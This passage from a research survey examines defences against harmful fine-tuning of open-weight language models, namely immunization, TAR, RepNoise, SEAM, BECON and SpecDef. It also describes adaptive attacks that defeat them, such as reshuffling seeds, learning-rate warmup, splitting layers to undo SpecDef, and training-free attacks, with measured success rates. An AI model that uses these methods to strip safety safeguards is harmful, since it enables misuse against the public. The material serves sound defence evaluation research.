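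Casper and colleagues describe a case in which even an attacker who uses a hosted fine-tuning service may have little need for stealth. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights might first offer fine-tuning as a trial, to see how people would misuse the model. It would have reason to leave the data unfiltered, since filters would hide the misuse it wants to observe. Users who know that nobody will block their data have little or no incentive to disguise it.

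This depends on what the users believe and want. Some may not trust the developer to leave their accounts open. Others may be waiting for the developer to publish the weights, and they would have a reason to behave well during the trial, because visible misuse could persuade the developer not to publish.

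## Training a model so that harmful fine-tuning fails

A developer that publishes a model's weights can protect the model against harmful fine-tuning only before release. Several research groups have tried to do this by training the model so that later harmful fine-tuning will fail or require too many resources, which they call immunization. Since the attacker controls the fine-tuning, the developer can rely on two limits, the attacker's budget and the attacker's need for a model that is still capable afterward.

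### Four conditions for an immunized model

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* proposes four conditions for judging such a defence: resistance, stability, generalization and trainability.

Resistance comes in a strong and a weak form. Let M*[t] be the immunized model after an attacker has trained it for t steps, f a measure of how harmful it is, and φ the most harm the defender will accept. Strong resistance requires

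f(M*[t]) ≤ φ for every t

so that no amount of training makes the model harmful. Weak resistance requires only

f(M*[t]) ≤ φ for every t ≤ T

where T is the number of steps the attacker can afford. The model may still become harmful, but only after the attacker's budget has run out.

The defender has to choose the threshold φ, and the paper recommends setting it to the harmfulness of the original safety-trained model before any attack. Under a laxer threshold, the defended model would only have to end up less harmful than an undefended one after the same attack. The paper treats that as a research goal, not an actual defence.

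Stability means that immunization must not make the model worse at ordinary work. If g measures ability on harmless tasks, M[0] is the model before immunization and M*[0] is the immunized model, then g(M*[0]) should be about equal to g(M[0]). This applies only at step 0, before the attacker starts fine-tuning. A model that starts producing gibberish during an attack can therefore satisfy both resistance and stability, because gibberish isn't harmful and honest users never see it.

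Generalization matters because the defender will not have the attacker's examples. A defence built on one set of toxic text should at least withstand an attack that uses different toxic text. The paper calls this in-domain generalization. Cross-domain generalization is harder. For example, a defence built on toxic text would also have to withstand an attack that uses harmful questions and answers.

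Trainability means that honest users can still fine-tune the model. The defended model should reach about the same score on a harmless task in t₁ steps as the original model does in t₂, with |t₁ − t₂| no larger than some small ε. The paper makes this condition optional, since a model that nobody can fine-tune is still safe from harmful fine-tuning. But if nobody could fine-tune the model, many people with innocent purposes would want to undo the defence.

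Trainability and generalization may conflict. A defence that generalized well enough to stop Qi and colleagues' attack, which fine-tunes a model on ten harmless examples of obedience, might also stop a customer from fine-tuning the model to follow instructions better.

Weak resistance is also of little use unless it adds a great deal of time and expense to an attack. The *Badllama 3* attack on Llama 3 8B takes five minutes and costs about $0.50. A defence that multiplied its number of steps by 100 would raise this to about eight hours and $50, which would hardly deter a serious attacker.

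### Rehearsing the attack

One way to prepare a model for an attack is to simulate the attack during training. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, wanted a model so hard to adapt to a harmful task that an attacker would do just as well to start from scratch. They measured the attacker's advantage from having the model as

best score after training the released model on n examples − best score after training a random network on the same n examples

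where the random network has the same design but no previous training. A perfect defence would reduce this to zero or less. They defined a similar measure for computation, the amount that an attacker saves by starting from the released model, but tested only the first.

Their method, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), repeats these steps:

1. Copy the current model and fine-tune the copy on the harmful task for K steps.
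2. Record the copy's loss on the harmful task after each step, ℓ₁ to ℓ_K.
3. Record the original's loss on a task it should still do well, ℓ_good.
4. Adjust the original's weights to reduce ℓ_good − (ℓ₁ + … + ℓ_K) / K.

The last step favours weights that leave the model bad at the harmful task even after fine-tuning. The method also tunes the simulated attacker's learning rate and output layer to lower the harmful loss, so the attacker gets better as training goes on. Gloaguen and colleagues simulate fine-tuning in a similar way for the opposite purpose, to plant backdoors that become active once the model is fine-tuned.

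If the harmful task is a choice between two labels, a model can get a very high loss by giving the wrong label every time, but an attacker could then reverse its answers. Henderson and colleagues therefore let the simulated attacker recalibrate the answers before they measured the loss.

The researchers tested MLAC on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using a collection of professional biographies. The model was supposed to recognise a person's profession but not their gender; recognising gender stood in for the harmful task. They replaced every pronoun with "they" or "their", because otherwise even a random network learned to identify gender with over 90% accuracy from ten examples. To simulate the attacker, they ran an automatic search over 50 combinations of learning rate, batch size, number of steps and frozen layers, and repeated it six times.

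The protected model gave the attacker almost no advantage over a random network, regardless of the number of examples. Simulating 16 fine-tuning steps was enough, even though the attacker could run up to 1,000. An older method that also trained the model to hide gender, but without simulating fine-tuning, had no visible effect.

Training against a short simulated attack protected the model against a much longer real one, which is encouraging. But the defender knew the harmful task in advance and had data for it, and the real attacker used the same kind of fine-tuning as the simulated one. Henderson and colleagues note that an attacker could instead reset part of the network. The attacker would then lose some of the benefit of pretraining, though perhaps not much.

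Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR, applies the idea to large language models. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, describe its training loss, which in simplified form is

average of P(attack(θ)) over the simulated attacks + λ × R(θ)

Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after several steps of simulated harmful fine-tuning. P is low if the attacked model still prefers a refusal to a harmful answer. MLAC only makes the attacked model bad at the harmful task, whereas TAR trains it to keep preferring refusals. R protects the model's ordinary ability. It is the loss on harmless text plus the squared distance between the model's internal activations on that text and those of the model before TAR training.

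TAR relies on real attacks resembling the simulated ones, and simulation takes a lot of compute because the defender has to run a new attack at every round of training. When Kuo and colleagues applied TAR to Llama models, they used 750 rounds with 4 to 16 simulated steps in each. An attacker has to succeed only once and can easily run hundreds of steps, or use a method such as abliteration, which involves no fine-tuning and so is not among the simulated attacks.

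Both methods are meant to increase the resources an attack requires. MLAC aims to make the attacker collect as much data as they would need without the model, while TAR aims to make them train for longer or search for an attack that the defender didn't simulate.

### Turning harmful content into noise

Some of the researchers behind the four conditions also developed RepNoise, short for representation noising. A model's representations are the lists of activations that a text produces inside the network. According to Wang and colleagues, RepNoise pushes the representations of harmful text towards Gaussian noise, random numbers that carry no information about the text. The training loss must therefore include a term that measures how far those representations are from noise. RepNoise also raises the loss on harmful answers, layer by layer.

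To see why this might help, consider a single layer that multiplies its inputs by a table of weights. In fine-tuning, the slope of the loss for one weight is

error at the weight's output × activation at its input

If two questions about explosives produce similar activations, a training step on one also changes the answer to the other. If their activations are unrelated noise instead, the step teaches the model little about the other question, so the attacker has to train on more examples or for longer.

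RepNoise therefore also works by increasing the amount of training an attacker needs. It assumes that the attacker won't train for long enough to rebuild useful representations of harmful text. It also assumes that the model represents the attacker's harmful text much as it represents the defender's, since the defender's training can't scramble representations of text unlike anything it covered. The layers must keep some information about harmful subjects, because the model still has to process ordinary text about them, such as chemistry lessons.

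### Making the attack ruin the model

Wang and colleagues argue that under defences of this kind, following the slope of the harmful loss still makes the model more harmful, so an attacker will overcome the added difficulty with a larger learning rate or more data. Their method, SEAM, is meant to make following that slope produce a useless model.

At each step of SEAM's training, the defender computes two gradients. A gradient is the full list of slopes, one for each weight, and fine-tuning moves the weights in the opposite direction to it. One gradient, g_harm, comes from harmful answers and the other, g_good, from ordinary instructions. The defender then trains the model to reduce

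−log(loss on harmful answers) + α × (loss on refusals) + β × cos(g_harm, g_good)

The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Lowering the third term pushes the gradients toward opposite directions. The first term moves the model away from harmful answers, so the attacker needs more steps and damages the model more along the way. The second term keeps the model refusing. Wang and colleagues found that training on refusals also preserved general ability better than training on ordinary text. They set α to 1 and β to 0.01.

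For a small step with learning rate η, the attacker's training changes the loss on ordinary tasks by about

−η × (length of g_harm) × (length of g_good) × cos(g_harm, g_good)

If both gradients have length 1 and η is 0.01, a cosine of 0 leaves the ordinary loss unchanged. A cosine of −0.5 raises it by 0.005 at every step, or by 0.5 over 100 steps if the gradients' lengths and the cosine stay the same.

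Training on the cosine directly would require the model's second derivatives, which are far too many to compute for a large model. SEAM estimates their effect by moving the weights slightly and measuring how the gradients change. Training takes only 500 steps, with 4,000 harmful and 4,000 ordinary examples.

Wang and colleagues tested SEAM on five Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They report that weak attacks, with low learning rates and little data, left the models with minimal harmfulness scores, while strong attacks made them collapse. Before any attack, the protected models kept their general abilities, and honest users could still fine-tune them.

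SEAM therefore mainly exploits the attacker's need for the model to stay capable, and unlike the other methods it could in principle provide strong resistance. It also assumes an attacker with more freedom than much earlier work did, including the choice of learning rate and optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes). But in the main tests, the attacker's harmful examples came from BeaverTails, the same collection the defender had used, so those tests measure only in-domain generalization, even though no example appeared in both sets.

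SEAM may be weaker against an attacker who anticipates it. Unless two gradients are exactly opposite, a small step in some direction lowers both losses. When their cosine is −0.5, an attacker can find such a direction by scaling the gradients to equal length, adding them and moving the opposite way. Mixing ordinary examples into the harmful data has a similar effect, and an open attacker may do this anyway to keep the model useful. Progress would still be slower than on an unprotected model, so SEAM would defend against this attacker by increasing the training budget needed.

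The gradients may also oppose each other less as the attack moves the weights away from where the defender trained them. And if the model did collapse, the attacker would lose only one training run.

### How curvature slows training

The rehearsal methods search for resistant weights by trial and error. Some researchers instead start from optimisation theory, which relates training speed to the curvature of the loss (how quickly its slope changes as the weights change).

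Suppose a model has only two weights, x and y, and the attacker's loss is

L = (a × x² + b × y²) / 2

The loss is lowest when both weights, x and y, are 0. It curves steeply along x, with curvature a, and gently along y, with a smaller curvature b. The ratio κ = a / b is the condition number. The slope is ax along x and by along y.

The attacker uses gradient descent, the basic training rule, and has to choose one learning rate for both weights. A rate above 2 / a would make x overshoot 0 and end up further away than it began, so the steep direction limits the rate for both. Suppose the attacker chooses 1 / a. Then x reaches 0 in a single step, but y only shrinks to

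y × (1 − b / a) = y × (1 − 1 / κ)

To bring y to a hundredth of its starting value, the attacker needs

t = ln 100 / −ln(1 − 1 / κ)

steps, which is about 44 when κ is 10 and about 4,600 when κ is 1,000. Making the condition number 100 times larger therefore makes the attack about 100 times longer.

But an attacker can use Newton's method, which divides each slope by the curvature in that direction. The new value of y is y − by / b, which is 0. x also becomes 0, so the attack takes one step at either condition number. A defence based on the condition number therefore depends on which optimiser the attacker uses. The 2024 immunization paper recommends Newton's method as a test for any defence that assumes gradient descent.

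Nobody can use the exact method on a large language model. For a model with 8 billion weights, the Hessian, a table of curvatures, has 8 billion rows and columns, or 64 quintillion entries. Attackers can use optimisers that approximate the method, though, and these help in some cases.

### Immunizing with the condition number

Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, turned this theory into a training method. They assume that the attacker freezes most of the network, the part that converts inputs into features, and trains only a linear classifier on top by gradient descent. They define an immunized network as one that gives the harmful task a much higher condition number than the raw data would, doesn't raise the condition number of its intended task, and still does that task well.

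Their training loss has three parts:

R_ill(harmful task) + R_well(main task) + loss on the main task

with weights to balance them. The first two depend on the curvatures in the Hessian of each task:

R_ill = 2 / (average squared curvature − smallest squared curvature)

R_well = (largest squared curvature − average squared curvature) / 2

Lowering R_ill raises the condition number by spreading the curvatures apart, and lowering R_well reduces it by bringing them together. Zheng and colleagues prove that a small enough step on either term alone moves the condition number in the intended direction, but they don't prove this for the three parts together.

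They also show that the method can't work if both datasets vary most and least in the same directions. The curvature of each task depends on how its data vary, and the two tasks share the same features, so in that case no set of features can make one task difficult to learn and the other easy. This could be a serious problem for language models, where harmful and harmless text on a subject may be very similar.

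In the simplest experiment, the main task was to predict the size of a house's plot, and the "harmful" task was to predict its sale price. The method multiplied the harmful task's condition number by 19 and reduced the main task's to about a twentieth of its original value. Zheng and colleagues divide the first change by the second to get a score of 356. The two changes contribute about equally to that score, but only the 19-fold increase would affect the attacker.

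That attacker would also have no reason to use gradient descent. The loss in this experiment is exactly quadratic, as in the example with two weights, and each house has only 79 features, so an ordinary computer can calculate the best classifier directly.

The effect was smaller on some deep networks. When the harmful task was recognising car models, the method multiplied the harmful condition number by 2.4 on ResNet18, an image classifier, and by 7.9 on a vision transformer. ResNet18's accuracy on its main task fell from 68.2% to 62.4%, while the transformer's rose by a percentage point. On both networks, the attacker's classifier learned more slowly than with the other methods tested. But if the number of steps grows in proportion to the condition number, increases of this size make very little extra work for an attacker.

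### Why curvature is not enough

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, found a gap in the theory behind this method. The theorem that Zheng and colleagues rely on gives an upper limit on the attacker's remaining distance from the best weights. This shows how long training could take at worst, but a defender needs to know how quickly it could succeed. In the example with two weights, the theorem guarantees that y will shrink a hundredfold within 88 steps at a condition number of 10, and within 9,206 at 1,000. Gradient descent took about half as many steps.

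An attacker also cares more about the loss than the distance. Take a = 1,000 and b = 1, and start with both weights at 1, where the loss is 500.5. One step of gradient descent brings x to 0 and y to 0.999. This cuts the loss by 99.9%, to about 0.5, even though the condition number is 1,000 and y has hardly moved. If a loss of 0.5 is low enough for the model to give harmful answers, the attack has succeeded.

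Nguyen and colleagues therefore derived a lower limit on the loss that remains. For a range of ordinary learning rates, and writing "gap" for the difference between the current loss and the lowest possible one, it has the form

gap after t steps ≥ (1 − 1 / κ)^(3t) × starting gap − c × (weighted sum of squared slopes along the way)

where c grows with the learning rate. A high condition number keeps the first part large, but steep slopes make the second part large too, and the guarantee disappears. The defender therefore needs both a high condition number and a plateau, a region around the released weights where the harmful loss has almost no slope.

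A plateau raises an obvious worry, because the slope is also close to zero at the bottom of a valley, where the model would be as harmful as training could make it. Under the assumptions of the theory,

gap ≤ (slope)² / (2 × smallest curvature)

With a slope of 0.1 and a smallest curvature of 1, the gap is at most 0.005, so the model would already be almost fully harmful. With a smallest curvature of 0.0001, the gap could be as large as 50. A plateau can therefore be far from the harmful optimum only if the loss is extremely flat in some direction.

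Their method, BECON, trains the model to reduce

loss on refusals + λ₁ × plateau term + λ₂ × s_min − λ₃ × s_max

The plateau term measures how much the harmful loss would fall if an attacker took one small step. BECON computes that step, compares the losses before and after it, and gives extra weight to the examples whose loss changes most. To avoid computing the Hessian, it splits a batch of harmful examples into groups and computes the gradient for each. It uses the smallest and largest squared lengths of these gradients, s_min and s_max, as stand-ins for the smallest and largest curvatures. The terms partly conflict because the last term rewards a steep slope for one group while the plateau term rewards a gentle slope for the whole batch, but both can be satisfied if the slopes of different groups cancel out.

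Nguyen and colleagues tested BECON's parts separately on a Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters, in a simulated hosted service where 20% of the customer's data was harmful. Without immunization, the model gave harmful replies to 23.9% of the test prompts. The curvature terms alone reduced this to 20.1%, the plateau term alone to 10.4%, and all the terms together to 3.7%. These results support their claim that curvature does little by itself, at least as BECON estimates it.

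They then let an attacker fine-tune the released weights on harmful data alone. The share of harmful replies depended on the number of passes through the data:

| Passes through the data | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 3.4% |
| 20 | 27.5% |
| 50 | 50.2% |
| 100 | 52.5% |

The learning rate mattered just as much. Raising it from 0.00001 to 0.0001 increased the share of harmful replies from 1.0% to 47.9%. Nguyen and colleagues say that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning "rather than preventing it". An attacker who runs ten times as many passes, or who uses a higher learning rate, gets past most of its protection.

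Immunization also had drawbacks for honest users. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 76.3% to 71.7%. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, the immunized model scored 16.0% and the ordinary one 18.2%, although the immunized model was better at sorting news articles. The proofs assume a smooth, bowl-shaped loss and an attacker who uses all the data at every step, neither of which is true of ordinary fine-tuning.

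### A limit on slowing the attacker

If a higher curvature slows training, a defender might try to make it enormous. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, do this without retraining the model. Their method, SpecDef, works on the singular values of a layer's weight table, which measure how strongly the layer stretches its inputs in different directions. It has three steps:

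1. Choose a few layers, such as five at random.
2. In each, multiply the largest singular values by a factor α, which may be a million or more.
3. Insert an extra layer next to each one that shrinks the same directions by the same factor.

The two changes cancel, so the model gives the same answers as before. Even with α at a billion, its scores on standard tests changed by no more than about one percentage point. But the loss now curves far more steeply, so an attacker has to lower the learning rate to keep the training stable. Many language models stop learning below a rate of about 0.000001. If the curvature is 10 million, the highest stable rate is 0.0000002, which leaves the model almost unchanged, and any higher rate wrecks it. SpecDef thus relies on the attacker having a limited budget and needing the model to stay capable.

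Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on harmful examples at five learning rates. With SpecDef's α set to a million, every run ruined the model within ten steps. They also fine-tuned an image model whose makers had suppressed its ability to show nudity. This restored nudity in about 119 of 205 images without SpecDef, and in none with SpecDef at an α of 10,000.

A smaller α can help the attacker. At the lowest learning rate, the unprotected Llama model took 293 steps to reach a harmfulness score of 60%. With α at 1,000, the three runs ended after an average of 33 steps with an average score of 67%, although at least one of them also damaged the model's language. Steeper slopes produce larger steps, which speed up training but make it unstable when they become too large.

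Rosati and colleagues also tried Sophia, AdaHessian and Muon, three optimisers that take some account of curvature. They easily undid earlier defences, but none got past SpecDef when α was high enough. Muon did best, but it too wrecked the model when α was 100,000. An approximation of the curvature that takes little compute may therefore fail where Newton's method with the exact curvature would succeed.

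An attacker who knows about SpecDef can undo it without a better optimiser. Rosati and colleagues point out that the attacker can multiply the weight table of each altered layer by that of the extra layer that compensates for it, which gives back the original layer.

A defender might hide the compensation better, but Rosati and colleagues prove that this wouldn't be enough. An attacker can split each layer into k layers that together compute the same function. If the original layer's largest singular value is M, each new layer's is only M^(1/k). When M is a million, that is 1,000 with two layers, 100 with three and 10 with six. The attacker adds at most (k − 1) × n layers to a network with n layers. The defender can square M with almost no effort, but the attacker can then get back to the same value by doubling k.

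The attack was tested on one protected layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had been trained to forget hazardous biology. With enough added layers, the model relearned the material within a few steps. The attacker needs expertise and must train a larger model, so SpecDef may still stop people who follow a standard fine-tuning recipe.

Rosati and colleagues argue that the result covers every defence that works by slowing the attacker's training, because none of the alternatives to raising the curvature looks promising. A defender could try to trap the model in a bad local minimum, which gradient descent cannot escape. But such minima are rare in large networks and hard to find, and adding random noise to the training can get the model out. A defender could also try to move the weights far from any harmful solution, but a pretrained model is already close to good solutions for most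 tasks. The proof assumes that the network's other components can't amplify signals without limit. It is less clear that the result covers SEAM, which tries not only to delay harmful training but to make it destroy the model.

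## How these defences hold up against an unrestricted attacker

Most of the evidence for immunization comes from the teams that designed the defences. A team typically picks a few learning rates and datasets, attacks its own protected model with them, and reports how harmful the model becomes. An open attacker can study the defence first and then try whatever data, learning rate, optimiser or method the designers did not test.

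Let A be the set of attacks that the attacker can afford and that leave the model capable enough to be useful. The defence works only if

largest H(a(θ)) over every attack a in A ≤ φ

where a(θ) stands for the weights after the attack, H for how much the model then helps with harmful requests, and φ for the most harm the defender will accept. Nobody can try every attack in A, so the worst result in a test is only a lower limit on the worst possible one. A single successful attack proves that the defence can fail, while a hundred unsuccessful ones prove only that those hundred didn't work.

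Averages over training runs can also understate the risk, because an attacker can train several times and keep the most harmful model. Suppose a defence withstands 80% of runs that differ only in the order of the examples. An attacker who tries five times succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%, and ten tries raise this to 89%.

An adaptive attack is one built to beat a particular defence. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, argue that any claim of resistance must be tested against such attacks. They point to image classifiers, where researchers have spent a decade breaking defences from leading conferences by slightly changing the attack. They accept that a defence can have limits. A safe with the American rating TL-15, for example, can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The designers of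 a defence could make a similarly limited claim if they tested everything within the limit.

### Repeating the attacks on RepNoise and TAR

Qi and colleagues tested the published versions of two defences: RepNoise, which turns the model's representations of harmful text into noise, and TAR, which simulates attacks during training. They attacked only with fine-tuning, which both defences are supposed to withstand.

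RepNoise's designers reported that the protected Llama 2 chat model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Their code always presented the examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues used the same model, code, data and settings but shuffled the examples, and ran each attack five times. The original results fell within the range of the new ones. But at the two higher of the three learning rates, the most harmful of the five runs left the protected model about as harmful as an unprotected one.

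Nguyen and colleagues later found the same instability when they compared RepNoise with their own method, BECON. They ran each attack with three random seeds, numbers that fix the shuffling and other random choices. After 20 passes through the harmful data, the RepNoise model gave harmful replies to 15.7%, 44.4% and 36.9% of the test prompts. The BECON model stayed between 24.6% and 27.5%, so RepNoise would have looked like the better defence if they had used only the first seed.

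Unlike RepNoise, the version of TAR that Qi and colleagues tested was meant to remove specialist knowledge related to biological weapons from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its designers measured this with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores 25%. The model scored about 70% without the defence and close to 25% with it. The designers reported that two of three fine-tuning attacks then failed completely and the third raised the score to about 45%. Qi and colleagues repeated each attack five times with different seeds, and the best run of each scored more than 60%.

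Qi and colleagues also replaced each team's own training program with a widely used one from Hugging Face. The attacks on both defences then became more reliable, and RepNoise added no protection.

They then looked at why TAR stopped only some attacks. During the first few steps of an attack, the gradients on the protected model were enormous, so the first updates could wreck the model before it had relearned anything. Many people who train models already avoid this by starting with a very low learning rate and raising it gradually. When the attack did the same, training stayed stable and the attack consistently recovered most of the lost score. TAR may therefore depend partly on the attacker's training going wrong at the beginning, which an attacker who knew this could prevent with a routine precaution.

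Neither defence had removed the harmful knowledge. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples was enough to make the RepNoise model answer many harmful questions again. The TAR model recovered most of its WMDP score after training on text that TAR's designers had chosen as safe for the model to remember. That text could not have taught the model the harmful knowledge, so the weights must still have contained it.

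### The reply from TAR's designers

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) answered these criticisms in a revision of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They confirmed that the order of the examples affects TAR's resistance, and reported two mistakes.

One weakness in the first published version of TAR came from its training data. The examples meant to preserve the model's ordinary abilities contained a lot of the biology that Tamirisa and colleagues were trying to suppress, so some of it could be recovered without changing the weights. When Qi and colleagues put the WMDP questions in the usual chat format and read the full replies, the model scored above 45% instead of 25%. Tamirisa and colleagues then cleaned the data and trained a new version without this weakness.

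The other mistake was in the software, where a standard component ignored the seeds that the team set and used a default seed instead. The test attacks therefore shuffled their data only in orders already used in the model's training. After the correction, TAR's resistance varied from run to run at 1,000 steps of fine-tuning but remained consistent at 500 steps in nearly all the attacks.

Qi and colleagues quote the original TAR paper as claiming resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. The revised paper claims "hundreds of steps". All the attack settings Qi and colleagues list for TAR run for 1,000 steps, so their results refute the original claim but don't directly test the new one.

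The two teams now agree on most of the facts but still summarise them differently. Tamirisa and colleagues report the average WMDP score over 26 attacks, which is 35.2% for biology with TAR and 70.5% without it. Qi and colleagues object to averaging across attacks. In the original TAR paper, 20 of the 28 attacks were the same kind of fine-tuning on the same data with different settings, and only two used LoRA, which got past TAR. If 26 attacks left the score at 27% and two raised it to 65%, the average would still be below 30%, but an attacker would use one of the two. In the revised paper, Tamirisa and colleagues say that TAR's resistance to LoRA and similar methods varies.

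Tamirisa and colleagues also showed that a developer can patch a known weakness. An attack that trained the model first on harmless text and then on biology raised the score on an earlier version of TAR to 58.7%. When the team added a short version of this attack to the rehearsals, the score after the full-length attack fell to 29.7%. A developer can do this only for attacks it discovers before release.

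### What the protection does to the model

TAR also damages the model before anyone attacks it. Qi and colleagues tested both published versions on a wider range of tasks than the designers had used:

| | No defence | TAR, first version | TAR, corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
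| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |

Tamirisa and colleagues measured the loss of ability on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, where the score dropped by only about ten points. The damage was much worse on tasks that required a written answer, where the model often wrote nonsense. The corrected version did so even for basic biology questions such as "What is microbiology?" The last row suggests that the training also weakened the refusals the model had learned earlier, so a developer that used TAR against biological weapons could end up with a model more willing to help with other crimes.

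RepNoise did almost no such damage. *Representation Noising* (2024), the paper that introduced it, reports that scores fell from 46% to 45% on MMLU and from 74% to 72% on school science questions. But RepNoise also gave less protection, at least against an attacker who runs the training more than once.

### One test for 21 models

Defences are hard to compare when each team picks its own attacks and measures. Hossain and colleagues used TamperBench to run the same tests on 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with an added defence.

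TamperBench used nine attacks on each model. Six fine-tune it on harmful data, two fine-tune it on harmless data to imitate an honest user, and one leaves the weights alone and alters the model's internal activations while it runs. For each of the 189 pairs of model and attack, an automatic search tried 40 combinations of settings, for a total of 7,560 trials. TamperBench reported each pair's highest StrongREJECT score among the trials that stayed within its 10% limit on lost ability.

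Three of the six harmful attacks come from research on hosted fine-tuning, but Hossain and colleagues ran them with only harmful data, as an open attacker could.

Every model's worst score was above 0.74. For undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the worst scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. The most effective attack, fine-tuning on harmful requests worded as jailbreaks, averaged 0.84 across the 21 models and did better than any other on 14 of them. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmful answers averaged 0.82 when it changed all the weights and 0.81 with LoRA, so an attacker gains little from the more elaborate method. The attack on internal activations was much weaker against the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

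Without the limit on lost ability, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59% and not far above guessing.

The larger models in this range were no more resistant to attack than the smaller ones. Hossain and colleagues tried a LoRA attack with 64 harmful examples and 30 combinations of settings on two larger models. Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version. The developers' ordinary post-training made no consistent difference either. After an attack, the post-trained models were usually slightly less harmful than the base models in the Qwen3 family, but slightly more harmful in the Llama 3 family.

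These scores are estimates of the worst case in the formula above. A longer search could find something worse, but the highest of 40 noisy scores also tends to be a little too high, so small differences between models mean very little.

Few developers publish tests like these. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported the results of harmful fine-tuning before release.

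### The defended models

Most of the five defended Llama models did no better than the undefended one. One of the five uses CRL, which trains the model to keep its representations of harmful and harmless text apart. After the malicious attacks, it had the same average score as the undefended model, 0.85, and its worst score was 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model. CRL did help when the fine-tuning data was harmless, lowering the average from 0.35 to 0.26, so it may be useful to someone who might weaken a model's refusals by accident.

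TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it also reduced the model's MMLU-Pro score before any attack to about 18%, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. About 8 points of the difference came from answers that weren't in the requested format, and the rest from more wrong answers. Hossain and colleagues apply the 10% limit to each model's own starting score, so an attacked TAR model could pass with only about 16%. An attacker who wanted a capable model would use the ordinary Llama model instead, so the loss of capability would mostly hurt honest users who chose the safer version.

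Hossain and colleagues also built their own versions of seven defences, using the settings from each original paper. They applied each defence to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which produced another 21 defended models. Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD changed the average harm score after malicious attacks by no more than 0.04 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. CTRL and T-Vaccine reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7% and 9%, which is no better than guessing, and the attacks still raised these models' average harm scores to at least 0.70. TAR lowered the average harm score from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

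Tamirisa and colleagues designed TAR mainly to suppress knowledge, which TamperBench doesn't measure because it tests whether models keep refusing. But their own results for refusal were also modest. After fine-tuning attacks, they report, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time on average with the TAR model, compared with 72.5% with the undefended one.

### The same defences against an attacker who has to hide

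Several of these teams designed their defences for a weaker attacker, so Hossain and colleagues also tested Booster and a version of TAR against a weakened LoRA attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. Booster trains the model so that a training step on harmful examples reduces the loss on harmful answers less than it normally would.

The experiment had three stages for each of the same three base models:

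1. Search 40 combinations of settings for the weakened attack that does most harm to the undefended model.
2. Search for the defence settings that best resist this attack.
3. Search again for the best weakened attack and the best full attack on the model that results.

With tuned settings, Booster cut the harm score on Qwen3-8B under the weakened attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full LoRA attack, the harm score was 0.82 or higher for both defences on all three models, with both the original and the tuned settings.

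The weakened attack has much the same limits as a poisoner or a customer of hosted fine-tuning. If each step used 16 examples, 64 steps would cover 1,024 examples, about 20 of them harmful. An attacker with the weights has no reason to accept either limit.

Booster can therefore be a good defence for a provider. The provider's checks keep the amount of harmful data small, and Booster makes that data less effective. Once the weights are public, nobody enforces the checks, and Booster by itself gives almost no protection. The same caution applies to any defence tested only with a small share of harmful data, because a low harm score in such a test, even if accurate, is little evidence of how the defence would perform on an open-weight model.

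The experiment removed both limits together, so it is less clear which one matters more. The 2023 attack that undid Llama 2's safety training in five steps used only harmful examples. This suggests that the share of harmful data may matter more than the number of steps, but Llama 2 had no special defence.

The benefit was also uneven. On Llama-3-8B, tuned Booster lowered the score under the weakened attack only from 0.56 to 0.41. The version of TAR lowered it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. But tuning usually made the defences less damaging. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, Booster lowered the MMLU-Pro score by 14 percentage points with its original settings and by 8 with the tuned ones.

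### Attacks that need no training

RepNoise, TAR and SEAM all assume that the attacker will fine-tune the model. SEAM, for instance, makes harmful training destroy the model's general ability, but this protection never comes into play if there is no training. Kuo and colleagues tested SEAM and TAR on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with two cheap attacks that involve none. The stronger of the two had 96 variants, and the researchers counted a harmful request as a success if any of the 96 produced a harmful answer. They also measured the success of a single variant, and of ten, after choosing the most promising ones on a separate set of requests. For SEAM, the results on three collections of harmful requests were:

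| | No attack | One chosen variant | Ten chosen variants | Best of all 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 2% | 58% | 70% | 73% |
| AdvBench | 0% | 84% | 96% | 96% |
| HarmBench | 1% | 8% | 93% | 93% |

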